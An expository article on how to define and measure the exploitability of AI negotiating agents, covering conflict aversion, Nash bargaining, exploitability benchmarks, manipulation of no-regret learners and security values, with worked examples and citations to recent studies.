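# Defining non-exploitability for negotiating agents

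## Why a negotiator that dislikes conflict can be exploited

A negotiator is exploitable, roughly, if the other side can use knowledge of how it negotiates to get a better deal at its expense. A non-exploitable negotiator lacks this weakness. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and it has become a practical concern now that people let software bargain for them. People who say that an agent should be non-exploitable often mean different things, but they are mostly concerned with the same problem. Negotiations can fail, usually leaving both sides worse off, and a negotiator that will give up a lot to avoid failure gives the other side a reason to ask for large concessions.

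### Agents, principals and surplus

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each, built on its Claude models, and let the agents trade the employees' belongings in a week-long market, with no human intervention once trading had begun. In the version of the market that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Each employee was a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent negotiates. What an agent pursues can differ from what its principal wants, which is known as the principal-agent problem. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes this problem as frequent in organisations of various kinds. One example is an agent that minds a failed negotiation more than its principal does.

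A negotiator's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does after every possible history of the negotiation. The *counterpart* is the other party, which may know or learn the policy and adapt to it. The counterpart's *best response* is whatever behaviour earns it the most against that policy.

Each party also has a *breakdown payoff*, which is what it receives if the two reach no agreement. The *surplus* is the total value that an agreement creates above the breakdown payoffs. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which players trade coloured chips that are worth different amounts to different players. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, selling it to the second player creates $0.70 of surplus, and the price determines how the two players split it.

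An agreement is *Pareto-optimal* if no other agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. This is a weak recommendation, because even a deal that gives one side the whole surplus is Pareto-optimal, since any change would make that side worse off.

### Dividing 10

In the example used throughout, a negotiator and its counterpart divide 10 units of money. If they agree on a split, each gets its share, and if they fail to agree, each gets 0, so the surplus is 10. We write the negotiator's share first. Nothing distinguishes one party from the other, so we stipulate that 5/5 is the fair split. In a real dispute, the parties may disagree about what is fair, which is often a large part of the problem.

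Suppose the counterpart makes a single proposal, which the negotiator accepts or refuses. Game theorists call this the ultimatum game. Two policies the negotiator might follow are "accept anything" and "accept only 5 or more":

| Offer to the negotiator | Result under "accept anything" | Result under "accept only 5 or more" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0/10 | breakdown, 0/0 |
| 3 | 3/7 | breakdown, 0/0 |
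| 5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| 6 | 6/4 | 6/4 |

If a counterpart knows that the negotiator will accept any offer, it offers 0 and keeps all 10. If it knows that the negotiator will accept only 5 or more, it offers exactly 5, because a lower offer would earn it nothing and a higher one would give money away. The counterpart is equally greedy in both cases, so the difference of 5 comes entirely from the negotiator's policy.

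The counterpart does have to know the agent's policy to exploit it. *Project Deal*'s agents could judge each other only by their messages, but AI systems may come to know much more about each other. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), an essay on agents that can make verifiable commitments to each other, describes a program for an agent called Alice. If she can prove that the other agent's program would eventually give in to her demands, she demands 100%. Otherwise she accepts no less than 50%, and fights if they disagree. Alice would take all 10 from an agent whose policy is "accept anything", but settle for 5 with one whose policy is "accept only 5 or more". A counterpart can learn nearly as much without a proof if it has dealt with the same agent fifty times or can practise on a copy of it.

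A negotiator can be exploited even if it doesn't dislike conflict. In their lecture notes on negotiation, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) assume only that both agents prefer any agreement to none, and observe that in a one-round game the proposer has all the power. A negotiator that cares only about money will accept 1 out of 10, because 1 is more than 0. It is exploitable because it won't refuse an offer when refusing would leave it worse off. Disliking conflict increases the loss from refusing. If breakdown feels like losing 4, then turning down an offer of 2 leaves the negotiator worse off by 6 instead of 2.

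The rule "accept only 5 or more" would make the negotiator harder to exploit, but it risks conflict when the counterpart is firm too. Principals would probably not object to the rule, because *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people judge an AI's refusal of an unfair offer on someone's behalf no less appropriate than a human's refusal. However, if the counterpart has fixed its demand at 6, the two demands add up to 11 and both sides get 0. DiGiovanni's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes how this could happen between two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same. It notes that a party can make such conflict less likely by lowering its demands, but that this makes it more exploitable.

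There is already some evidence that an aggressive negotiator can lose deals. MIT Sloan reports that at a competition for negotiating agents, an entrant called "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. A designer therefore has reason to look for a policy between accepting every unfair demand and refusing them all, such as refusing only often enough to make unfair demands unprofitable.

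### Aversion in preferences and aversion in policy

A negotiator that dislikes conflict accepts a worse deal for its principal to keep talks from breaking down. It can develop this behavior in two ways, which need different fixes.

The aversion may sit in the agent's preferences. Its principal values breakdown at 0, while the agent values it at, say, −4. Given those preferences the agent may be reasoning perfectly well when it accepts a bad deal. Some people want to build preferences of a related kind on purpose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that each extra unit of resources matters less to them than the last. Its running example is an AI with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. This AI would choose a 51% chance of about $394 over a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. The aim is safety: if such an AI turned out to have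 bad goals, people could cheaply pay it not to rebel. In a negotiation, however, being cheap to pay off is exactly what a counterpart hopes for. (The proposal concerns the AI's own wealth. The weakness would carry over to deals made for a principal only if the agent treated the principal's money in the same way.)

Or the aversion may sit in the policy. The agent attaches no special badness to breakdown, but its designers built or prompted it to concede. Several experiments with language models have varied this directly, by prompting agents to have more or less agreeable personalities:

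- In a refund negotiation, *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) found that highly agreeable agents had conceded more than 40% of the refund by the final turns, while disagreeable ones stayed below 10% for most of the dialogue. The agreeable agents also reached agreement more often.
- *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compared simulated disputes with human ones. For GPT-4, higher agreeableness predicted lower scores, both as buyer and as seller. Among humans no personality trait had a significant association with the score.
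- In low-stakes negotiations, *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) found that agreeableness improved most ratings of the conversation and moderately reduced the points the agent earned.

*Project Deal* provides evidence to the contrary. Some employees asked for friendly bargaining and others for hard bargaining, but aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. The difference may be partly explained by competition among buyers, which protects a mild seller in that market but is absent from a two-party dispute. Overall, the evidence suggests that prompting an agent to be nice often costs money, but the amount depends heavily on the setting and the model.

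Aversion to conflict in an agent's policy can look identical to aversion in its preferences, because the counterpart sees only concessions. The designer can fix a bad policy by writing a better one, but if the preferences are averse, a better rule may not hold. An agent told to refuse anything under 5, and free to reconsider, will want to break the rule when offered 3, because it ranks 3 far above the −4 it assigns to breakdown. Averse preferences also raise the question of whose score to use. A deal that brings 1 is a gain of 5 over breakdown by the agent's score, but it leaves the principal 1 better off than with no deal and 4 worse off than with a fair one. If the agent exists to serve the principal, the principal's score is the right one to use.

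### What visible aversion costs

In the ultimatum game, the counterpart makes the only proposal, which is itself a large advantage. A theory of what two equal bargainers would agree on helps show how much a negotiator loses by disliking conflict when neither side has such an advantage. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) provides the standard theory. It assumes two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences.

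Nash represented every possible agreement as a pair of utilities, one for each party. A utility is a number that measures how much a party values an outcome, on a scale where the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its results, weighted by their probabilities. One further pair represents breakdown. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one agreement from any such set, and Nash asked which rule would satisfy four conditions, which Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, state in plain terms:

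1. **Pareto optimality.** No feasible agreement is better for both parties than the selected one.
2. **Symmetry.** If nothing in the problem distinguishes the parties, they get equal utilities.
3. **Invariance.** Changing the units or the zero point of a party's utility scale does not change the underlying agreement.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Striking out options that the rule did not select leaves its selection unchanged.

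Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over breakdown.

To prove this, we can use invariance to rescale the utilities so that both breakdown payoffs are zero and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair of utilities can then add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between that pair and (1, 1), with enough weight on (1, 1), would have a product above 1, contradicting the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. All the feasible pairs therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric region bounded by the line on which the utilities add up to 2. In that region, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1). By the fourth condition, removing the points that weren't feasible in the original problem leaves the selection at (1, 1).

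If each party values money at face value and the negotiator's share of the 10 is u, the Nash product is u(10 − u). It equals 21 at a share of 3, 24 at 4, 25 at 5, and 24 at 6. The product is largest at 5, so the solution is a 5/5 split. This agrees with Nash's remark that bargainers who value money this way get the same money profit.

Now let breakdown cost the negotiator an extra c, so that its breakdown payoff is −c. Its gain from a share u becomes u + c, and the product to maximise is

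(u + c)(10 − u).

The slope of this expression is 10 − c − 2u, which is zero at

u = (10 − c)/2.

When c = 4, the negotiator's share falls from 5 to 3. The product is 7 × 7 = 49 at this split, compared with 9 × 5 = 45 at the even split. Each unit of aversion moves half a unit of money to the counterpart, so the negotiator gets nothing when c = 10.

In utility terms this is still an equal division, since each party is 7 better off than it would be after a breakdown. But 4 of the negotiator's 7 come from avoiding the conflict it dreads, which does not benefit its principal. The parties still divide the full 10, so the aversion only moves 2 from the negotiator's principal to the other principal. Anyone who looks only at total surplus will miss this loss.

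The negotiator's share depends on the difference between the two sides' aversion to conflict. If the counterpart loses an extra k from breakdown, the same calculation gives the negotiator (10 + k − c)/2, so two equally averse parties again get 5 each. The counterpart also has to know about the negotiator's aversion. Nash's bargainers know each other's preferences, but a counterpart unaware of c would have no reason to ask for 7.

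### Risk aversion and its limits

A related result in economics concerns risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. Holding out for a better deal is a gamble, because the talks may collapse. A negotiator that can have 3 for sure should hold out for 5 only if the chance of success is above 60%, or above 78% if c = 4. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under Nash's solution, replacing a negotiator with a more risk-averse one gives the other side more. For example, if the negotiator values a share u at √u and the counterpart values money at face value, the product √u(10 − u) is largest when the negotiator's share is about 3.3.

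The theorem has well-known limits. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that the effect can reverse when the agreement itself is a gamble that might leave a party worse off than breakdown, because a cautious party then needs better terms before it will sign. Osborne found that when bargainers are uncertain about each other, a party's greater risk aversion can hurt its opponent, and a party can even benefit from seeming more risk-averse than it is. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, call the relationship "highly fragile" and construct bargainers that are more cautious than a given rival about almost every gamble, yet tougher.

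This last result is little help to a conflict-averse negotiator, however, because its exceptions are gambles that might end in breakdown or in something about as bad. Rausser and Simon find that aversion to those gambles plays the pivotal role. A designer can therefore make an agent cautious about many things without weakening its bargaining position, but fear of breakdown does weaken it.

### How much of this happens in practice

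Actual counterparts may fall well short of a best response. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents information about what the other side valued. The agents picked up this information early and accurately, but it did not reliably get them better deals. Opening offers shaped the final agreements far more than the parties' priorities did. This suggests that those agents are weak exploiters but may still be easy to exploit, since a counterpart needs little skill to open with an extreme demand.

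The chip-trading experiment also suggests that accommodating negotiators can be exploited. Qian and colleagues found that two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, made conservative, concessionary proposals, which other language models usually accepted. Purpose-built programs that estimated the other players' valuations and proposed aggressively got the most surplus. But each kind of agent played only against its own kind, so the experiment didn't measure how much the aggressive programs would have taken from the accommodating models.

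Principals may not notice when they lose. Anthropic ran the *Project Deal* market four times, and in two of the runs a weaker Claude model replaced the stronger one as some employees' agent. Among items that sold at least twice across the four runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market with a median price of $12. Yet on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. If people can't tell that they are getting worse deals, somebody has to check the agent against an explicit standard, and there are four different questions to ask about its policy. Can a counterpart that studies the policy and adapts to it get more than its fair 5? What is the worst outcome the policy can lead to, whatever the counterpart does? Is the policy stable, meaning that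 neither side would do better by changing its behavior while the other's stays the same? And can the counterpart ever gain by lying about what it wants, or by threatening harm if it doesn't get it?

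## Measuring what a counterpart can gain by adapting to the negotiator

The most direct way to measure exploitability is to fix the negotiator's policy, compute the counterpart's best response to it, and see how much the counterpart earns. The hard part is choosing a benchmark for those earnings, since getting 5 out of 10 hardly counts as exploitation. Poker researchers have a standard benchmark, which works because in two-player poker, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Bargaining lacks this property, so evaluators have to choose a benchmark themselves.

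### Exploitability in zero-sum games

A two-player game is *zero-sum* if the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Two-player poker and the penalty kick are examples. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) use the penalty kick in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* to explain how a player can exploit a predictable opponent. Suppose the kicker wins 1 from the goalkeeper if they choose different sides, and loses 1 if they choose the same side. A player who chooses between the sides at random, with equal probability, breaks even on average whatever the other does. The *value* of a game to a player is the average payoff that the player can guarantee and that the opponent can prevent the player from exceeding, which is 0 for both players here. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value.

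Now suppose the goalkeeper dives left 70% of the time. A kicker who knows this always shoots right, wins 70% of the kicks and loses 30%, so earns 0.4 per kick. Under the usual definition, given in Fujii (2023), *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values*, a strategy's exploitability is the opponent's best-response payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff. The goalkeeper's exploitability is therefore 0.4 − 0 = 0.4.

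In a zero-sum game this number is also the player's worst-case loss. Let u(π, σ) be the player's average payoff when it follows policy π and its opponent follows policy σ, and let v be the value of the game to the player. The opponent then earns −u(π, σ), and the value of the game to the opponent is −v, so

exploitability of π = max over σ of [−u(π, σ)] − (−v) = v − min over σ of u(π, σ).

The second step uses only the fact that the largest value of −u is minus the smallest value of u. The right-hand side is the gap between the value of the game and the worst result that π can lead to. In poker, then, a single number measures both how much an opponent can gain by adapting and how badly the player can do. A player whose exploitability is zero could publish its strategy without being worse off.

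### Why NashConv scores a pair of policies

A related number, *NashConv*, measures how far a set of players is from a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of policies in which no player would do better by changing only its own. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, their guide to a software library for research on games, define it as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put. For a negotiator N with policy π and a counterpart C with policy σ,

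NashConv(π, σ) = [max over π′ of u_N(π′, σ) − u_N(π, σ)] + [max over σ′ of u_C(π, σ′) − u_C(π, σ)].

Some researchers also call NashConv exploitability. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses the two terms as synonyms, while OpenSpiel's measure of exploitability for two-player constant-sum games is half of NashConv. The double meaning causes little confusion in a zero-sum game, because the players' actual payoffs cancel in the NashConv sum, leaving the exploitability of one player's strategy plus that of the other's.

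In the division of 10, the payoffs don't cancel, because they add up to 10 after an agreement and 0 after a breakdown. Suppose a negotiator accepts only 5 or more. If the counterpart offers 5, the pair's NashConv is 0. If the counterpart offers 3, the negotiation breaks down. The counterpart could then gain 5 by offering 5, and the negotiator could gain 3 by accepting the offer of 3, so the pair's NashConv is 8, even though the negotiator's policy hasn't changed.

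The pair made up of "Accept anything" and a counterpart that offers 0 also has a NashConv of 0. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, because the counterpart already has all 10 and the negotiator gets nothing whether it accepts or refuses. So an agent that gives away everything can belong to a pair with a perfect score. Anyone who reads that a negotiating agent has "zero exploitability" should check which of the two numbers the evaluator computed.

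### Choosing a benchmark for bargaining

Fujii's formula subtracts the opponent's equilibrium payoff, but the division of 10 has no unique equilibrium payoff. For any threshold t between 0 and 10, the negotiator's policy "accept only t or more" and the counterpart's policy "offer t" form a Nash equilibrium. As with the threshold of 5, the counterpart does best by offering exactly t, and the negotiator can't get more than t by changing what it accepts. The counterpart's equilibrium payoff is 10 − t, so it can be anything from 0 to 10.

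One side's gain also need not be the other's loss. Against a negotiator that accepts only 5 or more, a counterpart can get at most 5, which is its fair share. If it offers 3 instead, the negotiator refuses and gets 0, which is 5 less than its own fair share. The negotiator's worst-case loss is therefore 5 even though the counterpart can gain nothing beyond its fair share, whereas in poker the two amounts would have to be equal. We therefore need to measure the counterpart's possible gain separately from the negotiator's security value, which is the payoff the negotiator can guarantee itself.

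For the counterpart's side, we define the *best-response gain* of a policy π as

G(π) = max over σ of u_C(π, σ) − b,

where b is the *benchmark payoff*, the amount above which the counterpart's earnings begin to count as exploitation. The maximum is a fact about the policy, while b is a judgement by the evaluator. Within one game, changing b shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so it never affects which of two policies is more exploitable. It does affect which policies pass.

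| Benchmark | b | "Accept anything" | "Accept only 3 or more" | "Accept only 5 or more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown payoff | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| An equilibrium payoff | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | −3 to 7 | −5 to 5 |
| Fair agreement | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Stackelberg value | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.99 | −4.99 |

**Breakdown payoff.** If b is 0, everything the counterpart earns counts as exploitation. An agent passes only if it never leaves the counterpart better off than no deal would, and few counterparts would bother to negotiate with such an agent. The number is still useful as a measure of how much of the surplus the counterpart can capture.

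**Equilibrium payoff.** An evaluator who uses this benchmark has to say which equilibrium. A common choice is to keep only equilibria in which the negotiator would want to carry out its refusals. But a negotiator that cares only about money prefers 0.01 to nothing, so this choice gives the proposer nearly everything. If the two sides swapped roles, the counterpart's benchmark would drop from nearly 10 to nearly 0. The benchmark then reflects who makes the offer, and an agent would pass just because it had the weaker role.

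**Fair agreement.** A benchmark of 5 comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by exploitation, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's fairness-based definition starts from the same idea. Its drawback is that somebody has to decide what is fair, and the counterpart may disagree. The evaluator should also calculate the fair agreement from the principal's payoffs, not the agent's. If the agent treats breakdown as a loss of 4, Nash's solution gives the principal 3 and the counterpart 7, as we saw. An evaluator who took 7 as the benchmark would then certify "accept only 3 or more" as unexploitable, because the agent's aversion to breakdown would have raised the benchmark by 2, exactly as much as it lowered the principal's share.

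The **Stackelberg value** is what a party can get by publicly committing to a strategy before the other party chooses its best response. In the division of 10, the counterpart commits to offering 0.01. A negotiator that cares only about money accepts, and the counterpart keeps 9.99. If the negotiator breaks ties in the counterpart's favour, as is commonly assumed, the counterpart can offer 0 and keep all 10.

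Requiring that a counterpart gain no more than the Stackelberg value is therefore a very weak standard for a negotiator. "Accept anything" is the most exploitable policy possible in this game, yet it lets the counterpart gain at most one cent more than that value. The standard is even weaker when the agent is averse to conflict. If the counterpart could demand payments on top of the 10, an agent that values breakdown at −4 would pay almost 4 to avoid it, which would raise the Stackelberg value to nearly 14.

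### Agents that learn from repeated negotiations

Most research on the manipulation of learning agents uses the Stackelberg value, or something close to it, as the benchmark. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) describes the typical approach as comparing what a party earns by adapting with what it could earn from a fixed strategy. Readers need to know the benchmark to judge how much a theorem guarantees when it shows that a learning algorithm is "non-manipulable".

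These theorems concern a *learner* that plays the same game many times against an *optimizer*, who knows the learner's algorithm and plans ahead. They rely on *regret*, which is the difference between what an agent would have earned by playing the best single action in every round and what it actually earned, with the other side's moves unchanged. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

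Requiring an agent to be a no-regret learner penalises firmness. Suppose the counterpart offers 1 in every round. With the offers held fixed, each refusal adds 1 to the negotiator's regret, so a no-regret learner must end up accepting almost every time. The calculation leaves out the possibility that refusals would have brought better offers. If an agent values breakdown at −4, each refusal adds 5 to its regret, so it has even more reason to give in.

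Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, works through a small version of this. A proposer chooses between splitting $10 evenly and keeping $8 for itself. The responder always accepts the even split, and it learns how often to accept the other one. If the proposer is fair with probability f and the responder accepts unfair offers with probability a, the responder's average payoff is

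5f + 2(1 − f)a.

This always increases with a, so a responder that adjusts a in whichever direction currently raises its payoff drifts towards accepting everything. The proposer earns 8a from an unfair offer and 5 from a fair one, so it prefers to be fair whenever a is below 5/8. The responder would benefit from keeping a below 5/8, but a simple learner ignores its own influence on f. Hutter found that a learner sometimes lowers its acceptance rate if it anticipates the proposer's adjustments and gives them enough weight.

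#### Beating the Stackelberg value

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much an optimizer can earn against a learner in general. Under mild assumptions, the optimizer can always get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round by playing its Stackelberg strategy repeatedly until the learner settles on a best response. It can do better against many popular algorithms because they are *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose an action whose past record is clearly worse than the best action's.

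The game they use to prove this has three actions for the learner. In the version below, the optimizer chooses the row, and the learner's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer wants the learner to play Right while it plays Bottom, but the learner prefers Middle if the optimizer commits to Bottom more than half the time.

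Now let the optimizer play Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for another 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the best record:

1. During the first 500 rounds, the learner plays Left and builds up a record of 50 for it. The record of Middle falls to −500, while that of Right stays at 0.
2. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round, so its record is back at 0 after 50 rounds.
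3. The learner then switches to Right and stays there for the remaining 450 rounds. Middle would now pay 1 per round, but its record only climbs back to 0 at the very end.

The optimizer earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 0.9 per round overall, instead of 0. The learner has no regret at all, since it earned 0 in total and would have earned no more by playing any single column throughout. But it would have earned more by switching to Middle in exactly those rounds in which it played Right.

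*Swap regret* detects this mistake. It compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned under any rule of the form "whenever you played Right, play Middle instead". Here that rule would have earned 450 more. Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the optimizer's average payoff per round can exceed its Stackelberg value only by an amount that vanishes over time. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, low swap regret means that this action was close to a best response to the mixture of moves the optimizer played in those rounds. The optimizer could have committed to that mixture from the start, so its average in each group is at most the Stackelberg value, plus a small amount due to the learner's remaining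 regret.

That remainder can be large in practice. Hartline constructs a game in which the optimizer may gain 1 per round above its Stackelberg value of 0 against a learner with average regret ε, however small ε is. We can infer little from a long-run guarantee about an agent that will negotiate fifty times.

Zero-sum games are safer for the learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis explain that each unit the optimizer gains is a unit the learner loses, so the learner's regret directly limits the optimizer's gain. They show that the optimizer can still extract something, typically on the order of the square root of the number of rounds, even if the learner gets noisy feedback. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 units over 10,000 rounds. In games that aren't zero-sum, ordinary regret provides no comparable limit.

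#### What the guarantees are worth to a negotiator

A Stackelberg guarantee offers less protection the more a committed counterpart could take anyway. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who repeatedly offers an item to a buyer whose value for it changes from round to round and is known only to the buyer. Suppose this value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best fixed price is 0.5, at which the buyer buys half the time, so the seller earns 0.25 per round and the buyer keeps 0.125 on average. Against a mean-based buyer, the seller can earn almost the full average value of 0.5, leaving the buyer with nothing. The seller does this by giving the item away early on, which lures the buyer into high bids, and then charging high prices. The paper also describes a different learning algorithm against which the seller can do no better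 than the fixed price. The guarantee is worth having for this buyer because the seller doesn't know the buyer's value, which keeps the Stackelberg value low.

In the division of 10, the counterpart knows everything it needs to, and the same guarantee gives the learner almost no protection. If the counterpart offers 0.01 in every round, a learner with no swap regret learns to accept it. The learner is still "non-manipulable" because the counterpart can't improve on 9.99 with a more sophisticated strategy.

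*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) offers a broader way to compare learners that don't know what the optimizer wants. It calls an algorithm *Pareto-dominated* if another does at least as well against every possible optimizer and much better against some. In some games, popular mean-based algorithms are dominated. Algorithms with no swap regret are never dominated, but neither are infinitely many others, so this result doesn't prove that minimising swap regret is best.

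The paper's main tool is to treat a learning algorithm as a *menu* of long-run outcomes from which the counterpart picks its favourite, which is a useful way to think about any negotiator. "Accept anything" puts 0/10 on the menu, with nothing for the negotiator and 10 for the counterpart. Under "accept only 5 or more", the counterpart's best option is 5/5. A learner with no swap regret has 0.01/9.99 on its menu. The firm rule earns far more than the learner against a greedy counterpart, but it earns nothing against one that needs at least 6 to cover its costs, while the learner earns a little, so neither policy dominates the other. The paper suggests choosing the menu first and then building an algorithm that produces it, which seems like good advice for a designer who knows which deals the agent ought to refuse.

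Later work has extended the guarantees to new settings without making the benchmark much stricter:

- **Several moves in a row.** Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, cover games with sequences of moves, such as bargaining with offers and counteroffers. They define a new kind of swap regret, show that keeping it low is both necessary and sufficient to hold an opponent to its Stackelberg value, and give an efficient algorithm that does so. However, calculating this regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so a principal can't in general expect to audit an agent this way from its transcripts.
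- **Budgets.** *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) provides an algorithm for a learner that must not overspend. It holds any adaptive optimizer to a Stackelberg-type benchmark, plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.
- **Several learners.** Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider many sellers' algorithms facing one marketplace owner. Even if each algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may be able to manipulate them as a group. The sellers can prevent this if they all run suitable algorithms, but each round then requires computing a Nash equilibrium, which is believed to be intractable in general.

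Collina and colleagues call learners non-manipulable if an optimizer earns no more by adapting to them than by repeating one fixed mixture of moves against them. A negotiator that accepts every offer meets this definition, because a counterpart that always offers 0 can't gain anything by varying its offers.

The most a counterpart can gain against a learning agent may also be hard to compute. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) presents hardness results for finding the counterpart's most profitable strategy, which may involve deliberately creating situations that no fixed commitment would produce. Evaluators who train a counterpart to approximate a best response therefore get only a lower bound on this gain.

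### Counting only gains at the negotiator's expense

The definition of best-response gain still needs a correction, because it also counts gains that do not come at the negotiator's expense. Suppose two firms haggling over a price would normally settle on a deal worth 5 to each. The counterpart studies the negotiator, realises that the negotiator has spare warehouse space, and proposes delivery in one batch instead of three, which makes the deal worth 7 to the negotiator and 6 to the counterpart. With a benchmark of 5, the best-response gain is at least 1, even though the counterpart has not exploited the negotiator, who is also better off.

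To fix this, we can set a benchmark for each side, a for the negotiator and b for the counterpart, and say that the counterpart exploits the negotiator only if it gets more than b *while the negotiator's principal gets less than a*. When the parties always divide exactly 10, the correction changes nothing, since the counterpart can get more than 5 only if the negotiator gets less. It matters when some deals are worth more in total than others. Without it, a designer trying to minimise the best-response gain might build an agent that rejects the 7/6 deal and insists on 5/5. This would stop the counterpart from gaining 1, but the agent's own principal would get 2 less and the total surplus would fall by 3.

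The correction can be too generous if the benchmark is out of date. Once the parties know that deals worth 13 are available, a counterpart might propose taking 7.9 and leaving the negotiator 5.1. The negotiator gets more than 5, so by the old benchmark this isn't exploitation. But if the parties can divide the 13 freely, an even split would give each of them 6.5, and the counterpart gets 1.4 more than that at the negotiator's expense. It is safer to calculate the benchmark from the deals that are possible, including any that the counterpart discovers.

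Research on learning agents needs the same correction. In the three-column game above, the optimizer gained 0.9 per round over its Stackelberg value. The learner ended with 0, the same as it would have earned if the optimizer had committed to playing Top and Bottom half the time each. The learner lost nothing by that comparison, but it earned 450 less than it would have by playing Middle at the right time.

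Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, found cases in which both sides come out ahead. They studied an employer who pays a worker a bonus for success, where the worker is a mean-based learner. In their main example, success is worth 1 to the employer, and the worker has three options:

| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
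| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

The best fixed bonus is either 1/3, which brings moderate effort, or 2/3, which brings full effort. Both earn the employer 1/3 per round. But the employer can do better by offering slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the relationship and nothing for the second. The worker makes full effort at first. When the bonus disappears, the worker drops to moderate effort and stays there until the end, because moderate effort still has a good record from the first half. The employer earns 1/3 per round in the first half and 1/2 in the second, for an average of 5/12.

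Whether the worker loses anything from this apparent exploitation depends on which fixed contract we compare it with. The worker gains 1/6 per round in the first half and loses 1/6 per round in the second, when it works for free, so it ends with about 0. A fixed bonus of 2/3 would have given it 1/6 per round, but a fixed bonus of 1/3, which is equally good for the employer, would also have given it 0. Guruganesh and colleagues also prove that in a substantial range of other such problems, both the employer and the worker do better under the employer's best changing contract than under the best fixed one. An agent that no one could manipulate would miss out on these gains. They also find that the employer's advantage shrinks quickly if it doesn't know when the relationship will end, so a principal worried about this kind of manipulation could keep the end date secret.

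With a fair benchmark and this correction, "accept only 5 or more" has a best-response gain of 0 in the division of 10. A conflict-averse negotiator can meet the standard if something holds it to the rule when it would rather take 3. It loses no surplus against a counterpart that plays its best response, because the two agree on 5/5. But the measure assumes that the counterpart plays its best response. If the counterpart has already committed to demanding 6, both sides get 0, and the negotiator's best-response gain is still 0.

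## Guaranteeing a minimum outcome against any counterpart

Since a real counterpart may be stubborn, confused or spiteful, some principals will want a guarantee that holds whatever the counterpart does. The largest average payoff that a party can guarantee itself in this way is its *security value*. For the negotiator N it is

max over π of [min over σ of u_N(π, σ)].

For each policy π, we find the counterpart behaviour σ that gives the worst result, then choose the policy whose worst result is highest. Game theorists call that result the maximin value.

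### Why a single negotiation guarantees almost nothing

When a deal needs both parties' consent and the counterpart can do no harm beyond refusing, the security value is the breakdown payoff. The negotiator can always get that much by refusing every deal. No policy can guarantee more, because the counterpart can refuse every deal too.

Suppose an agent is selling a bicycle that is worth 100 to its principal and 200 to the buyer. The agent's security value is 100. An agent that accepts any price above 100 meets this standard, even if it sells for 101 and leaves the buyer with 99 of the 100 units of surplus. In the division of 10, the security value is 0, and an agent that accepts any offer secures it just as well as one that accepts only 5 or more.

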